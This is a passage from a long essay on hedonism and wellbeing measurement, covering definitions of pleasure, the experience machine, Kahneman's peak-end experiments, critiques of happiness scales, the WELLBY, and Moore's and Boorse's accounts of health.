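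Feldman's best counterexample is a scientist who makes himself dizzy for his research and gradually comes to want the dizziness for its own sake, although it still isn't pleasant. Heathwood denies that this is possible. He argues that if the scientist is really attracted to the sensation, then he likes it and so finds it pleasant. On his view, people who deny this are projecting their own tastes onto the scientist, as Heathwood's mother would be if she found his vindaloo painful and concluded that he couldn't be enjoying it.

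Heathwood's answer to the pins and needles example is less convincing. He argues that a person who wants the sensation because it is interesting has given a reason, so she does not want it for its own sake. But people who want a massage to continue also give a reason, usually that it feels good. Heathwood has to say that "it feels good" only repeats that they want it, while "it's interesting" is a real reason. A defender of hedonic tone would see no ground for treating the two answers differently.

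How independent the definition is also depends on what desire is. Heathwood describes desire as favouring something, or giving it a mental "thumbs up", rather than as an urge to act. Shaver notes that some philosophers understand desires as appearances of the good. If they are right, wanting a sensation for its own sake is hardly different from finding it desirable, and Heathwood's definition is very close to Sidgwick's. If desire is closer to a motive, the definition is more independent but also more exposed to the objection about tickling.

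### Wanting without liking

Neuroscience gives some support to Sidgwick's distinction between how much a feeling moves people and how pleasant it is. Kent Berridge separates "wanting", which is how strongly someone is drawn to a thing or an action, from "liking", which is the pleasure of getting it. The two normally go together, but one can occur without the other, most strikingly in people with electrodes implanted in brain regions that researchers had called pleasure centres.

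These people could stimulate their own brains by pressing a button, and they felt compelled to do it. Shaver notes that they reported sexual arousal, a desire to drink, alternating sensations of hot and cold, and anxiety, which is not how most people would describe great pleasure. In a 2008 review, Berridge and Morten Kringelbach suggested that the current made the button and the act of pressing it intensely "wanted". Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer cite these cases in support of Sidgwick, since the subjects craved more stimulation but did not find the feeling desirable.

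Shaver calls this reading controversial, because the arousal may have been pleasant. Even so, the cases show that effort can mislead as a measure of pleasure. An official who followed Bain would have to rank pressing the button among the greatest pleasures, and she could not account for the subjects' anxiety. Heathwood's definition still holds, because it depends on wanting the feeling rather than on wanting to press. It holds for the same reason in the case of Parfit's addict, who craves a drug that gives him no pleasure.

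To discover that subjects wanted the stimulation more than they liked it, however, researchers needed evidence of liking other than the pressing. With human subjects, that evidence came mostly from their own accounts of how the stimulation felt, as Sidgwick's definition would lead one to expect.

### Mill's higher pleasures

Another difficulty with asking people which feelings they prefer is that they may prefer one pleasure to another for reasons other than how pleasant it is. John Stuart Mill allowed for this in his version of utilitarianism. Bentham had held that pushpin, a simple children's game, is as good as poetry if it gives the same quantity of pleasure. Mill thought that pleasures also differ in quality. By his test, one pleasure is more desirable than another if nearly everyone who has experienced both prefers it, apart from any feeling of moral obligation. It is superior in quality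 if they would not give it up for any amount of the other.

In *Hedonism*, the third chapter of *Principia*, Moore argues that Mill cannot hold this and remain a hedonist. The judges' preference may show only that poetry is more pleasant than pushpin, in which case Mill has returned to Bentham's measure. Otherwise it shows that poetry is better in some way its pleasantness doesn't explain, and then something besides pleasure is good. Moore compares Mill to someone who holds that colour is the only good thing and that red is better than blue. Red and blue are equally colours, so anyone who ranks them must be using a second standard.

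Sidgwick had similarly thought that when people prefer a "nobler" pleasure which is less pleasant, they really prefer something about the circumstances in which it arises. A reader may choose a demanding tragedy over a comedy she would enjoy more because she values understanding grief, in which case she is not comparing the two feelings merely as feelings.

Mill's one way out is to deny that pleasantness is a single quality. Sinhababu, who himself believes in a single tone, allows that if pleasures felt good in fundamentally different ways, each way would have its own kind of goodness. Mill could then say that poetry feels good in a better way than pushpin does. He would still be a hedonist, since nothing except pleasure would be good. But he could no longer add up pleasures on one scale, and he would need competent judges to say how much each kind was worth. An official could easily count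 the judges' preferences, but she would have to decide who was competent, and she would be relying on their views about value rather than measuring a feeling.

### The experience machine

The reader who chooses the tragedy seems to care about something besides how her life feels. Robert Nozick's experience machine, introduced in 1974, is the best-known argument that most people do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes a version from 1989. In that version, the machine can give anyone any experience she likes, such as writing a great poem or loving someone who loves her back. It feels exactly like the real thing, and she can program the rest of her life in advance.

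If only pleasure is good for people, a life in the machine would be at least as good as any real life, and usually better. Most people who hear the story say they would refuse. *Freebie Problem* (Weijers and Nicholls, 2018) divides the argument from this reaction into two claims. The first is that the vast majority of reasonable people prefer reality, even when told to ignore their responsibilities to others. The second is that the best explanation of this preference is that reality matters to them for its own sake.

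Critics have concentrated on the explanation. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn’t Matter*, argues that people may refuse because they are averse to risk and prefer whatever life they already have, a tendency that psychologists call status quo bias. He had tested the idea some years earlier by turning the story around. He asked 72 American undergraduates to imagine learning that their lives so far had been simulated, and offered them the chance to unplug. The Chronicle of Higher Education gives the results:

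| What the students heard about their real life | Share who chose to unplug |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| They are in a maximum security prison | 13% |
| They are multimillionaire artists in Monaco | 50% |

If nearly everyone cared greatly about reality for its own sake, far more than 54% should have unplugged when they knew nothing bad about it. But a simple concern for pleasure doesn't fit the results either, since half of the students turned down what sounds like a very pleasant life in Monaco. An attachment to the life they knew would explain both findings. The sample was small, though. The percentages fit three groups of 24, in which case the 54% and 50% results differ by only one student.

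In *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, Weijers also blamed status quo bias. He changed Nozick's story a little at a time in his surveys. Removing distracting details raised the share of people choosing the machine by 16 percentage points. Asking people to choose for a stranger raised it by another 12, and arranging the story so that neither life was the stranger's status quo raised it by 12 more, for a total of 40 points.

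These surveys seriously weaken the claim that almost everyone prefers reality, but they don't show that preferring reality is a mistake. Basil Smith objected that people who leave De Brigard's machine must start again among strangers, so the students may have stayed for the sake of their relationships. If so, status quo bias was weaker than it looked. But this would not help the hedonist much, since someone who gives up a more pleasant life to stay with her friends seems to value them as more than a source of pleasure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses an expertise objection, that philosophers are better than untrained respondents at judging such cases. This objection would be more persuasive if philosophers had shown that their training protects them from status quo bias.

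A hedonist has two better replies. The first is that people's choices show what they want, and people can want things that do nothing for their wellbeing. A woman may want a stranger she met on a train to recover from an illness, but if she never hears of him again, it is hard to see how his recovery makes her own life go better. The desire for contact with reality may be similar. The second reply explains why people came to value reality so highly. Sidgwick observed that common sense praises knowledge, art and other ideals roughly in proportion to the happiness they produce. Losing touch with reality usually harms people, so they would learn to value contact with it even if it were only a means to happiness, and this habit could persist when they imagine a machine in which the harm never comes.

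Moore tried to show that some things are good even if they make no difference to anyone's experience. He imagined two worlds that nobody will ever see, one full of mountains, rivers and sunsets and the other a heap of filth, and thought it better for the beautiful one to exist. Sidgwick had expected no one to find it rational to aim at beauty that nobody could contemplate. People still disagree about this example, and it is weaker evidence against hedonism than the experience machine, because a person who imagines the beautiful world can hardly avoid enjoying the thought of it.

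### Can people see that pleasure is good?

So far the hedonist has defended himself by explaining away opposing intuitions. Sinhababu offers a positive argument, which starts from the extent of moral disagreement. His most vivid example is from the end of the *Odyssey*, where Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for insolence and for sleeping with his mother's suitors. The poem treats the killings as a minor part of a happy ending. Sinhababu's argument runs roughly as follows:

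1. People disagree widely about fundamental moral questions, and in each disagreement at least one side is wrong. Moral error is therefore widespread.
2. When error about a subject is widespread, people should keep only those beliefs that they formed in a reliable way.
3. Looking inward to see what an experience is like is generally reliable, and it shows people that pleasure is good.
4. The other ways of forming moral beliefs are unreliable.
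5. So people should keep the belief that pleasure is good, along with whatever follows from it, and give up the rest of their moral beliefs.

Sinhababu thinks a person can notice the goodness of a pleasure the way she notices the brightness of her experience when she looks at a lemon. Even Eric Schwitzgebel, a leading sceptic about introspection, grants that people can tell whether they are in serious pain. Some people call certain pleasures bad, such as sexual pleasure, but Sinhababu attributes these judgments to guilt or disgust, which he considers less reliable than introspection. He concludes that other people's pleasures must also be good, since they feel like one's own.

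Sinhababu's argument depends on introspection being reliable, but philosophers who introspect disagree about whether pleasures share any quality at all, so introspection seems less reliable about pleasure than about serious pain. He could fall back on the view that there are several kinds of pleasant feeling, each good in its own way, but he would then lose the single quantity that made hedonism attractive as a moral target.

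The step from how a feeling seems to whether it has value is also doubtful. Joe Carlsmith argues in a 2022 essay that if the value of pleasure is something beyond the feeling itself, direct acquaintance with the feeling does not explain how anyone could be acquainted with its value. Sinhababu's answer is that goodness may be identical to pleasure, as water is to H2O. He admits that this isn't enough, since people might feel pleasure without being able to tell that it was goodness. So he proposes that moral feelings such as hope and delight represent what is good by sharing its pleasant character, much as sympathetic sadness represents a friend's sadness. His argument depends on this theory, but he leaves its defence for another occasion.

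Shaver suggests a more modest argument on Sidgwick's behalf. If a feeling seems desirable to the person having it, that is some reason to believe it is desirable, unless there is a reason to distrust the appearance. A new computer may seem desirable and turn out to be useless, but nobody can make this mistake about a feeling she values only for how it feels. Someone might still distrust the appearance on the grounds that evolution would have made injuries feel terrible whether or not pain is bad, but few people in severe pain would find this persuasive.

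Shaver's argument supports the claim that pleasure is *a* good, which Moore explicitly declined to dispute. He rejected the claim that pleasure is the only good, and defending that claim still requires either explaining away the attraction of reality or accepting Sinhababu's scepticism about every other value. The weaker claim is enough for a minister who funds pain relief alongside schools and libraries. But if she were told to increase only pleasure, she would have to connect people to an experience machine if she had one that worked.

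## How pleasure and happiness are measured

An official told to increase pleasure has to know how much each option would produce. Bentham gave a procedure for adding up pleasures but no unit for measuring their intensity. Later writers proposed units, asked people to rate their feelings as they had them, and eventually turned to surveys in which people score their whole lives.

### Bentham's list and Edgeworth's unit

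In the fourth chapter of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, Bentham named seven things that determine how much a pleasure or pain counts. They are its intensity, its duration, its certainty, its nearness in time, its "fecundity" (the chance that more feelings of the same kind will follow), its "purity" (the chance that feelings of the opposite kind won't) and its extent, which is the number of people affected. To assess a proposed law, a legislator picks one person affected, adds up the pleasures the law will bring her and subtracts the pains. He then does the same for everyone else affected and adds up the results. Bentham didn't expect anyone to work through this before every decision, but he thought that judgements would become more exact the closer they came to this procedure.

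A legislator can estimate most of these quantities with a clock, a census or some knowledge of probabilities, but he has no comparable way to estimate intensity. Bentham claimed that people already calculate this way when they value land, since they pay more for an estate that they will hold for longer or receive sooner. But his example leaves out intensity, the hardest quantity to measure. He admitted that people never consider how intense the pleasures from the land will be, because that depends on how each owner uses it.

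In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed measuring the intensity of pleasure in units of the smallest increase a person can notice, and he treated all such increases as equal. He counted one person's enjoyment of one unit of intensity for one unit of time as one unit of pleasure, which allowed him to add up pleasure over times and people. He thought that utilitarians could not avoid comparing different people's pleasures. He wrote that they can't even spend sixpence without asking whether to make a few people more comfortable or to support more people in less comfort.

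Edgeworth called the equality of his units "a first principle incapable of proof" and compared it to the assumption in probability theory that cases nobody can tell apart are equally likely. But two increases in pleasure can be equally hard to notice without being equally large. Suppose a trained wine taster can distinguish twenty levels of enjoyment between indifference and delight, while a beginner can distinguish only ten. By Edgeworth's measure, the taster's delight is twice as great, although she may simply be better at telling her feelings apart.

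The weakness matters because Edgeworth drew conclusions about who should get what. He compared distributing wealth to distributing fuel among engines of different efficiency, and argued that the greatest total happiness may require giving more to those who are more capable of pleasure. Baccini (2025) recounts in *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* that he applied this idea to human races, sexes and classes, using the apparent neutrality of science to justify the hierarchies of his day. Yet he had no instrument that could measure anyone's capacity for pleasure. He conceded that "atoms of pleasure" are hard to tell apart, and claimed only that people can observe where there is more pleasure and where there is less. Such observations can't justify giving one class more than another, because that would require comparing the sizes of their gains.

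### Sidgwick's two assumptions

Edgeworth hoped to confirm Sidgwick's case for utilitarianism with mathematics, but Sidgwick expected much less from measurement. He pointed out that anyone who adds up pleasures assumes that each pleasure has a definite degree and that people can find out what it is. He had doubts about both assumptions.

A pleasure exists only while someone feels it, and it has a degree only in comparison with other feelings, which the person usually isn't having at the time. To compare the pleasures of a swim and a concert, she has to imagine feeling both together, exactly as she felt them separately, and she can't check the result by experience. Sidgwick still accepted that pleasures have definite degrees, because reflection strongly suggests it and nothing in experience contradicts it.

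Sidgwick was more troubled by how anyone could know the degrees of pleasure. Even over a good dinner, he wrote, he often couldn't say which of two dishes gave him more pleasure. His judgement wavered far more when he compared labour with rest, or scientific understanding with kindness to others. A person's mood also makes her more sensitive to some pleasures than to others, and she may never be in a neutral mood in which to judge them all.

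The zero point of a pleasure scale, where a feeling is neither pleasant nor painful, is also hard to locate. Plato argued that some intense bodily pleasures are only relief from pain, which is neutral but seems pleasant by contrast. Sidgwick replied that a person's own consciousness is the final authority on what she is feeling now. But to say *how* pleasant the feeling is, she must compare it with another, which she usually has to imagine and may imagine wrongly. He concluded that an exact scale measured from a zero of perfect indifference is an ideal, and that people can never tell how close their estimates come to it.

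Sidgwick's remedy was to make many estimates in different moods and average them. Averaging reduces errors that vary from one occasion to the next, but not an error that people make in the same direction every time. Psychologists later found such an error in how people remember pain.

### Adding up moments

Economists effectively gave up on measuring feelings when they turned from pleasures to preferences, according to the Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales*. One reason was that people's choices seemed to provide all the information needed, since a rational person would choose whatever gave her the best experience.

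In *Back to Bentham*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) describe a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters. One gives him an electric shock whenever he takes out the toast. He gasps and pulls back his hand, but by the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he uses either toaster without preference. An observer couldn't tell from his choices that one toaster hurts him.

Kahneman and his co-authors proposed to measure *instant utility*, which is how good or bad an experience feels at a moment. People can report it during the experience, for example by moving a knob. They also argued that the scale has a natural zero. Someone who keeps one hand in a pail of warm water and the other in a slightly warmer pail will eventually report that both feel neither hot nor cold. The neutral feeling is the same in both hands even though the temperatures differ, and Kahneman's group thought that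 "neither pleasant nor unpleasant" could likewise serve as a fixed point for pleasure. This partly answers Sidgwick, because people can recognise the zero when they feel it. It doesn't answer Plato, who could say that hands adapted to warm water show how contrast misleads.

Edgeworth had imagined a machine that would trace a person's pleasure as a curve over time, so that the area between the curve and the zero line would be her quantity of happiness. Kahneman and his co-authors worked out when such an area is meaningful. In their theory, total utility has to meet these conditions:

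1. Adding a neutral period to an experience makes it neither better nor worse.
2. Raising the instant utility at any moment never makes the whole worse.
3. Replacing one part of an experience with a part that is better overall makes the whole better, whatever comes before or after.

They proved that these conditions hold exactly when experiences can be ranked by the formula

total utility = ∫ *v*(*u*(*t*)) d*t*,

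where *u*(*t*) is the rating at time *t* and *v* is a function that never decreases and gives a neutral rating the value zero. The function *v* is there because the ratings may show only the order of feelings. Suppose one patient rates her pain 2, 5 and 8 in three successive minutes, and another rates his 5, 5 and 5. Both sets of ratings sum to 15. But if the severity of pain rises with the square of the rating, the totals are 93 and 75, and the first patient suffered more.

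A researcher can add the raw ratings only if a stronger condition holds. When the ratings of two experiences rise by the same amount for the same length of time, the order of the two experiences must not change. One extra point is then worth the same at every level, as an interval scale requires.

Someone has to determine the function *v* by judging, for instance, whether a minute of pain at 8 is as bad as two minutes at 4, because a pain meter cannot measure this. This judgement is difficult to separate from one about which experience is worse to have, although a hedonist may regard it as a judgement only about how much pain there was, with no moral content. Kahneman and his co-authors also limited their theory to cases where someone has already made a separate value judgement that pleasure and pain are the relevant criterion. They claimed to show how to add up experience, but left open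 whether it is the right thing to increase.

Like a plain sum, this formula ignores the order of events. Yet order seems to matter, since a walk is more tiring after a morning of tennis than after a morning at a desk. Kahneman and his co-authors answered that the ratings for the walk would already be lower after tennis, so the sum accounts for the effect. *Back to Kahneman* (2024) objects that the ratings must then capture every relevant aspect of how each moment feels, and that each episode must be fully independent of any others it might be combined with. Episodes that meet both requirements may be hard to find. They are probably easiest to find among short episodes of physical pain, which most of the experiments studied.

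### Choosing more pain

Suppose a patient rates her pain 2, 5 and 8 during a three-minute procedure, a total of 15. If the doctor adds two milder minutes, rated 4 and 2, the total rises to 21. Kahneman and his colleagues found that people's memories of an episode depend mostly on the average of its worst moment and its end. Here that average falls from 8 to 5, so the patient will probably remember the longer procedure as less painful, although it includes all the pain of the shorter one plus two more minutes of pain.

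They tested this with cold water. Each of 32 participants held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the experimenter secretly warmed the water to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When asked which trial to repeat, 69% chose the longer one. The preference came mainly from the 21 people whose pain ratings fell clearly during the extra half-minute, 17 of whom chose the longer trial. Among the other 11, only five did. In a repeat of the experiment with 37 new participants, 65% chose the longer trial.

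The participants went wrong when they compared their memories of the two trials. Most could say which trial was longer, so they had not simply forgotten the durations. They also did not think more pain was better, since people in other experiments who saw a long and a short pattern of pain described side by side almost always chose the short one.

Another possible explanation is that people misunderstand the question. Someone asked how painful an operation was may reasonably describe its worst moment, without meaning that its length was unimportant. Barbara Fredrickson and Kahneman guarded against this in a study of short film clips, some pleasant and some disgusting. They asked participants to help choose clips for future viewers, and to rank the unpleasant ones by how much each would add to the viewers' overall discomfort. Whether a clip lasted about 45 seconds or about two minutes still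 had no effect on the rankings.

Doctors found a similar pattern in patients having a colonoscopy, an often painful bowel examination. Patients at a Toronto hospital rated their discomfort every minute and later rated the total pain. Kahneman and colleagues report a correlation of 0.67 between these later ratings and the average of the discomfort ratings at the worst and final moments. The correlation with the length of the procedure was only 0.03, although some procedures lasted far longer than others.

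Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, then tried to improve patients' memories of the procedure. They randomly assigned 682 patients to a normal colonoscopy or one in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument at rest for up to three minutes before removing it.

| | Normal procedure | Extended procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Pain in the final minutes (0–10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
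| Remembered discomfort (0–10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

The effect on memory was small but unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in return rates could easily have been due to chance, although it became statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' medical history, the reason for the procedure and what the doctors found.

This trial supports the claim that people prefer to repeat more pain, but less strongly than the cold-water study does. The extended procedures lasted less than a minute longer on average, and patients in that group happened to report slightly less pain throughout, so average pain multiplied by average duration was about the same for both groups. The trial also only partly supports the formula of averaging the worst moment and the end. Patients' memories correlated better with their average pain (0.56)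 than with pain at the worst moment (0.44) or in the final minutes (0.33) separately. But duration again made little difference to remembered pain (0.10), so that finding is more secure than the exact formula.

### The sum or the memory?

An official who wants to reduce pain must decide whether to reduce the sum of the ratings or the pain that patients remember. The choice can affect how long a hospital should make a procedure last, because prolonging it sometimes reduces the pain patients remember but adds to the sum.

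Someone who aims at the sum of momentary feelings can accept the obvious argument for relying on memory, which is that memories have consequences. A patient who remembers a colonoscopy as terrible may dread the next one or refuse it, and die of a cancer that doctors could have caught. Dread and cancer are both unpleasant, so both belong in a sum that covers the patient's whole life. An extra minute of mild discomfort may be well worth it if it leaves a better memory, just as an injection is, but that doesn't show that the longer procedure hurt less.

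A stronger argument for relying on memory is that the patient has authority over her own life. If she would rather repeat the longer trial, it may seem arrogant to tell her that she is wrong. Kahneman and his co-authors did not want to defend paternalism, and thought that freedom and the danger of abusing power were good reasons to leave people's choices alone. But in the cold-water experiment, respecting people's judgement doesn't clearly favour memory, because people who see both options laid out choose less pain. For short episodes like these, the sum is the better target, and memory matters as a cause of later pleasure and pain.

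It is less clear that the sum of momentary feelings is the better measure for a whole life. Someone looking back on ten years may care about what she achieved and whether things improved, and she isn't necessarily mistaken if she gives these more weight than the number of pleasant hours. The experiments showed that memory is a poor record of feeling, but they all concerned short episodes in which people had little to do except feel something, so they don't show that feeling is all that matters when people judge their lives.

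### How far apart are the answers?

Most of the evidence about happiness comes from surveys, because governments can't ask everyone to rate their feelings continuously all day. The American General Social Survey, for example, asks people whether they are "very happy", "pretty happy" or "not too happy". Researchers commonly code the answers as 3, 2 and 1 and compare averages, which assumes that the steps between answers are equal.

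Suppose everyone in group A rates their happiness as 2, while half of group B answers 1 and the other half 3. Which group is happier on average depends on whether the difference in happiness between 1 and 2 is larger or smaller than the difference between 2 and 3.

| Values given to the three answers | Average of A | Average of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 1, 2.6, 3 | 2.6 | 2 |

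All three codings keep the answers in the same order, so nothing in the answers themselves reveals which is right.

Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, made the stronger argument that even knowing the exact boundaries between answers would not be enough, because people who give the same answer may not be equally happy. "Pretty happy" covers a range, and group A might be near the bottom of it while group B is near the top. Without assumptions about where people are within each range, a three-answer survey can show that A is happier on average only if nobody in A gives the lowest answer, nobody in B gives the highest, and the share of A giving the highest answer is at least as large as the share of B giving the middle one. Real surveys almost never meet these conditions.

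Researchers can draw more conclusions if they assume a shape for the distribution of happiness, usually a normal distribution (a bell curve). But Bond and Lang showed that this isn't enough to rank two groups by average happiness if one group varies more than the other. Suppose that on some scale group A has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while group B has an average of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 1, so A's average is higher. Now suppose that a person with score *h* really has happiness e^*h*. Everyone keeps the same rank, but the gaps at the top become wider. For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the average of e^*h* is e^(μ + σ²/2), which is about 3.1 for A and 4.1 for B. B's average is now higher because its happiest members pull it up.

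In a 2018 empirical appendix, Bond and Lang examined nine well-known results about happiness, including the effects of marriage, children and disability and the apparent decline in women's happiness. They could reverse all nine by changing the assumed distribution of happiness, although some needed much more extreme changes than others. They saw no good reason to prefer a normal distribution to a skewed one like that of income.

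Bond and Lang also tested whether different groups use the answers in the same way. If men report being happier than women, they may be happier, or they may have lower standards for calling themselves happy. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations using a scale with only three answers. With four or more, they can test whether the groups use the scale differently, provided that happiness follows a normal distribution or a skewed variant of it. In every case where Bond and Lang could run this test, they rejected the assumption that the groups used the scale in the same way.

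Medical Xpress (2019) quotes Lang's advice to look instead at indicators such as suicide, longevity and illness. Bond added that people find a single score "really seductive" but that it usually makes for poor policy. Several indicators give more information than one, but an official with a fixed budget must still decide how to weigh longevity against illness, which was the health minister's original problem.

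### What the replies establish

Kaiser and Vendrik showed in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* (2020) that changing the numbers assigned to the answers can reverse a result only if the effect runs in opposite directions at different points on the scale. If unemployment lowers reported happiness everywhere on the scale, no set of numbers that keeps the answers in order can make it appear to raise happiness.

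Their example is the Easterlin paradox, the finding that average happiness doesn't rise as a country gets richer over time. As American incomes grew between 1973 and 2006, the share of people who were "very happy" fell, but so did the share who were "not too happy". If the three possible answers are scored 1, 2 and 3 from least to most happy, as is usual, average happiness falls slightly. If the top answer is scored 2.47 instead, the average doesn't change, and if it is scored lower than that, the average rises. But even when the top two answers get the same score, the rise is too small to rule out chance.

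Kaiser and Vendrik also argued that most reversals require people to use the scale in implausibly uneven ways. The philosopher Michael Plant argues that people treat the steps on the scale as equal because they want researchers to understand them, and equal steps are the most natural reading for both sides to settle on. Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald found in 2022 that people's satisfaction with their jobs, housing and health predicts whether they later leave or make a change, and that the relation is close to a straight line. This evidence is useful because researchers can observe whether someone quits a job, but it supports equal steps only if the tendency to quit itself changes evenly with dissatisfaction.

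Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, using a survey of 1,268 UK adults. They told half of the adults to treat the steps on a life satisfaction scale as equal, and compared their answers with the other half's. They asked people to rate their own height and weight from 0 to 10, then compared the ratings with their heights in centimetres and weights in kilograms. They also asked people to use sliders to show how far apart they took the answers to be, and 42% of those who did this indicated equal steps.

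Kaiser and Lepinteur scored unevenness from 0, when all steps are equal, to 1, when the whole scale consists of one jump between two neighbouring answers. Their four methods gave scores between 0.105 and 0.151. For example, a scale from 0 to 10 scores 0.15 if nine of its ten steps are worth 0.85 and the other is worth 2.35. People therefore use the scale unevenly, but much less so than the worst cases require. However, the methods gave different results for which steps are larger, so researchers can't simply correct for the unevenness.

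The same survey is relevant to Bond and Lang's point about people who give the same answer. Kaiser and Lepinteur asked respondents where they fell within their chosen answer, and adding this detail did not significantly change the estimated effects of standard characteristics such as unemployment. This is reassuring, although it relies on people using the finer scale evenly.

They then re-analysed 73 published papers on wellbeing. About 20% of the main results changed sign under some plausible degree of unevenness in the steps between answers, and about 60% did if only the order of the answers counted. Bond and Lang were therefore right that order alone supports few conclusions, but most published findings about whether something raises or lowers wellbeing still hold when the steps are realistically uneven.

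Findings about how much something matters are less secure. Under plausible assumptions, the harm of unemployment relative to the benefit of income could vary by a factor of ten, and a minister choosing between a job programme and cash payments needs to know this ratio. The analysis also assumes that different people use the scale in roughly the same way, so it doesn't refute Bond and Lang's evidence that groups differ.

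### The WELLBY

Governments have begun to use these scores anyway. The *WELLBY*, or wellbeing-adjusted life year, is one point of life satisfaction on a 0-to-10 scale for one person for one year. A programme that raises 500 people's satisfaction by half a point for two years produces 500 WELLBYs. The UK Treasury's guidance on appraising public spending lets departments count benefits in WELLBYs, so that they can compare programmes that otherwise have little in common. The scores come from asking people "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", which is the Office for National Statistics wording that Kaiser and Lepinteur used.

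People answer this question by judging their lives, and that judgment may differ from how their lives feel. Suppose a woman leaves an easy job to care for her dying father. Her days become tiring and sad, so hourly ratings of how she feels would fall. But she thinks she is living as she should, and her life satisfaction rises from 6 to 7. After a year the official records a gain of one WELLBY, even though her hourly ratings would add up to a loss. A hedonist has to say that the WELLBY is wrong here. It fits better with desire theories that prioritize what people want for their lives as a whole.

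An official can record a person's life satisfaction rating without endorsing it, as with Sidgwick's definition of pleasure. But Sidgwick asked people to judge a feeling merely as a feeling, while a life satisfaction rating can reflect anything about a person's life. A man may give his life 9 out of 10 partly because he trusts his business partner, who is stealing from him. His pleasure in the partnership is real, but his rating rests partly on a false belief. People may also report high satisfaction because they have learned to expect little. An official who uses the WELLBY has to decide whether to accept such ratings or correct them, and to correct them she needs her own view of what makes a life go well.

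Adding up judgements of life satisfaction over time is also harder to justify than adding up moments of pleasure. If a woman is proud of having raised her children, she feels the pride again whenever she thinks of them, and a hedonist can count each occasion. But her yearly satisfaction scores may be repeated judgements of the same achievement, and it isn't obvious that ten such judgements make it ten times as valuable.

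The scale also lacks a clear neutral point, the score at which living longer is neither good nor bad for someone. The health minister needs one to compare hip replacements with the cancer drug. Suppose a new hip raises life satisfaction by 0.2 points for ten years, so 1,000 operations produce 2,000 WELLBYs. The drug adds 400 years of life, which patients rate at 6. If the neutral point is 0, the drug produces 2,400 WELLBYs and the minister should buy it. If it is 2, the drug produces 1,600 and she should pay for the hips.

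## Health as normal function and health as a good condition

A government that gives up on measuring happiness might try to improve health instead, since doctors can detect disease with scans and blood tests, and hardly anyone doubts that health is worth having. But in *Naturalistic Ethics*, the second chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore argued that "health" has two senses, one that science can define and another in which health is obviously good.

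In section 27, Moore asked what a scientist could mean by "health". It can't be whatever nature produces, because nature also produces disease. Moore could think of only one definition in natural terms, the normal state of an organism, and on that definition it is an open question whether health is good. Outstanding excellence, such as that of Socrates or Shakespeare, is never normal. In everyday speech "healthy" often implies "good", which makes health good by definition, but the word then no longer has its medical meaning. Moore compared people who confuse the two senses to someone who learns that "bull" can mean an Irish joke or an animal and concludes that the joke must be the animal.

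Moore was willing to believe that health is good, but he objected to treating this as obvious, which he thought was a dangerous mistake. Some books of his time had argued that genius is abnormal and therefore diseased, and had suggested that people should therefore not encourage it. Their argument defines disease as abnormality and then relies on the ordinary assumption that disease is bad.

### Boorse's definition

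Health can't simply be the normal state, since red hair is unusual but perfectly healthy. The philosopher Christopher Boorse (1977), in *Health as a Theoretical Concept*, offered a more careful definition that still contains no evaluative word. He took health to be the absence of disease, and used "disease" in a broad medical sense that includes injuries and birth defects. His definition has four clauses:

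1. The reference class, the group with which a doctor compares the patient, is "a natural class of organisms of uniform functional design". Specifically, it is an age group of one sex of a species.
2. A normal function of a part or process is the contribution that it typically makes, in a statistical sense, to the survival and reproduction of individual members of that class.
3. Health is normal functional ability. Each internal part must be ready, whenever a typical occasion arises, to perform all its normal functions at least as efficiently as is typical.
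4. A disease is a type of internal state that impairs health by reducing one or more functional abilities below typical efficiency.

Boorse uses the word "function" in a non-evaluative sense, to mean a causal contribution to a goal. The heart's function is to pump blood, rather than to make a sound, because pumping keeps animals alive. He said that he took his goals, survival and reproduction, from physiology textbooks, and conceded that biologists could choose others, such as the survival of the species. He also conceded that how far below average a function must fall to count as diseased is a conventional choice.

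The definition explains some puzzling facts about medicine. Human bodies typically make insulin but not vitamin C, so only the failure to make insulin is a disease. A diabetic who stays well by injecting insulin still has diabetes, because her pancreas isn't ready to perform its normal function.

Only functions *below* the typical level count as diseased, so Socrates and Shakespeare are no longer counterexamples, and a marathon runner's unusually strong heart is healthy. But Moore's question remains open, as Boorse's own examples show. Cowpox could save someone's life during a smallpox epidemic, and short sight could keep a man out of the infantry. Both are diseases on his account, yet desirable in these circumstances. He thought that whether a person has a disease is a question of fact, separate from whether anyone should do something about it.

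### Four hard cases

Boorse compares people only with others of their own age, so he does not count the ordinary decline of old age as a disease. Suppose a drug gave every eighty-year-old the hearing of a forty-year-old. A health minister using his definition as her target could not claim any improvement, because people with typical hearing for their age had nothing wrong with them before.

Doctors don't always compare like with like in this way. In 1994, the World Health Organization defined osteoporosis as a bone density at least 2.5 standard deviations below the average for *young* adults (Binney, 2022, *Osteoporosis and risk of fracture*). Many older women have osteoporosis by this standard, even if their bones are typical for their age. Boorse has replied that biologists haven't settled whether old age is a distinct stage in the design of the human species. If it isn't, young adults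 may be the right comparison for everyone older. But menopause would then be a disease too, which he admits medicine doesn't seem ready to accept.

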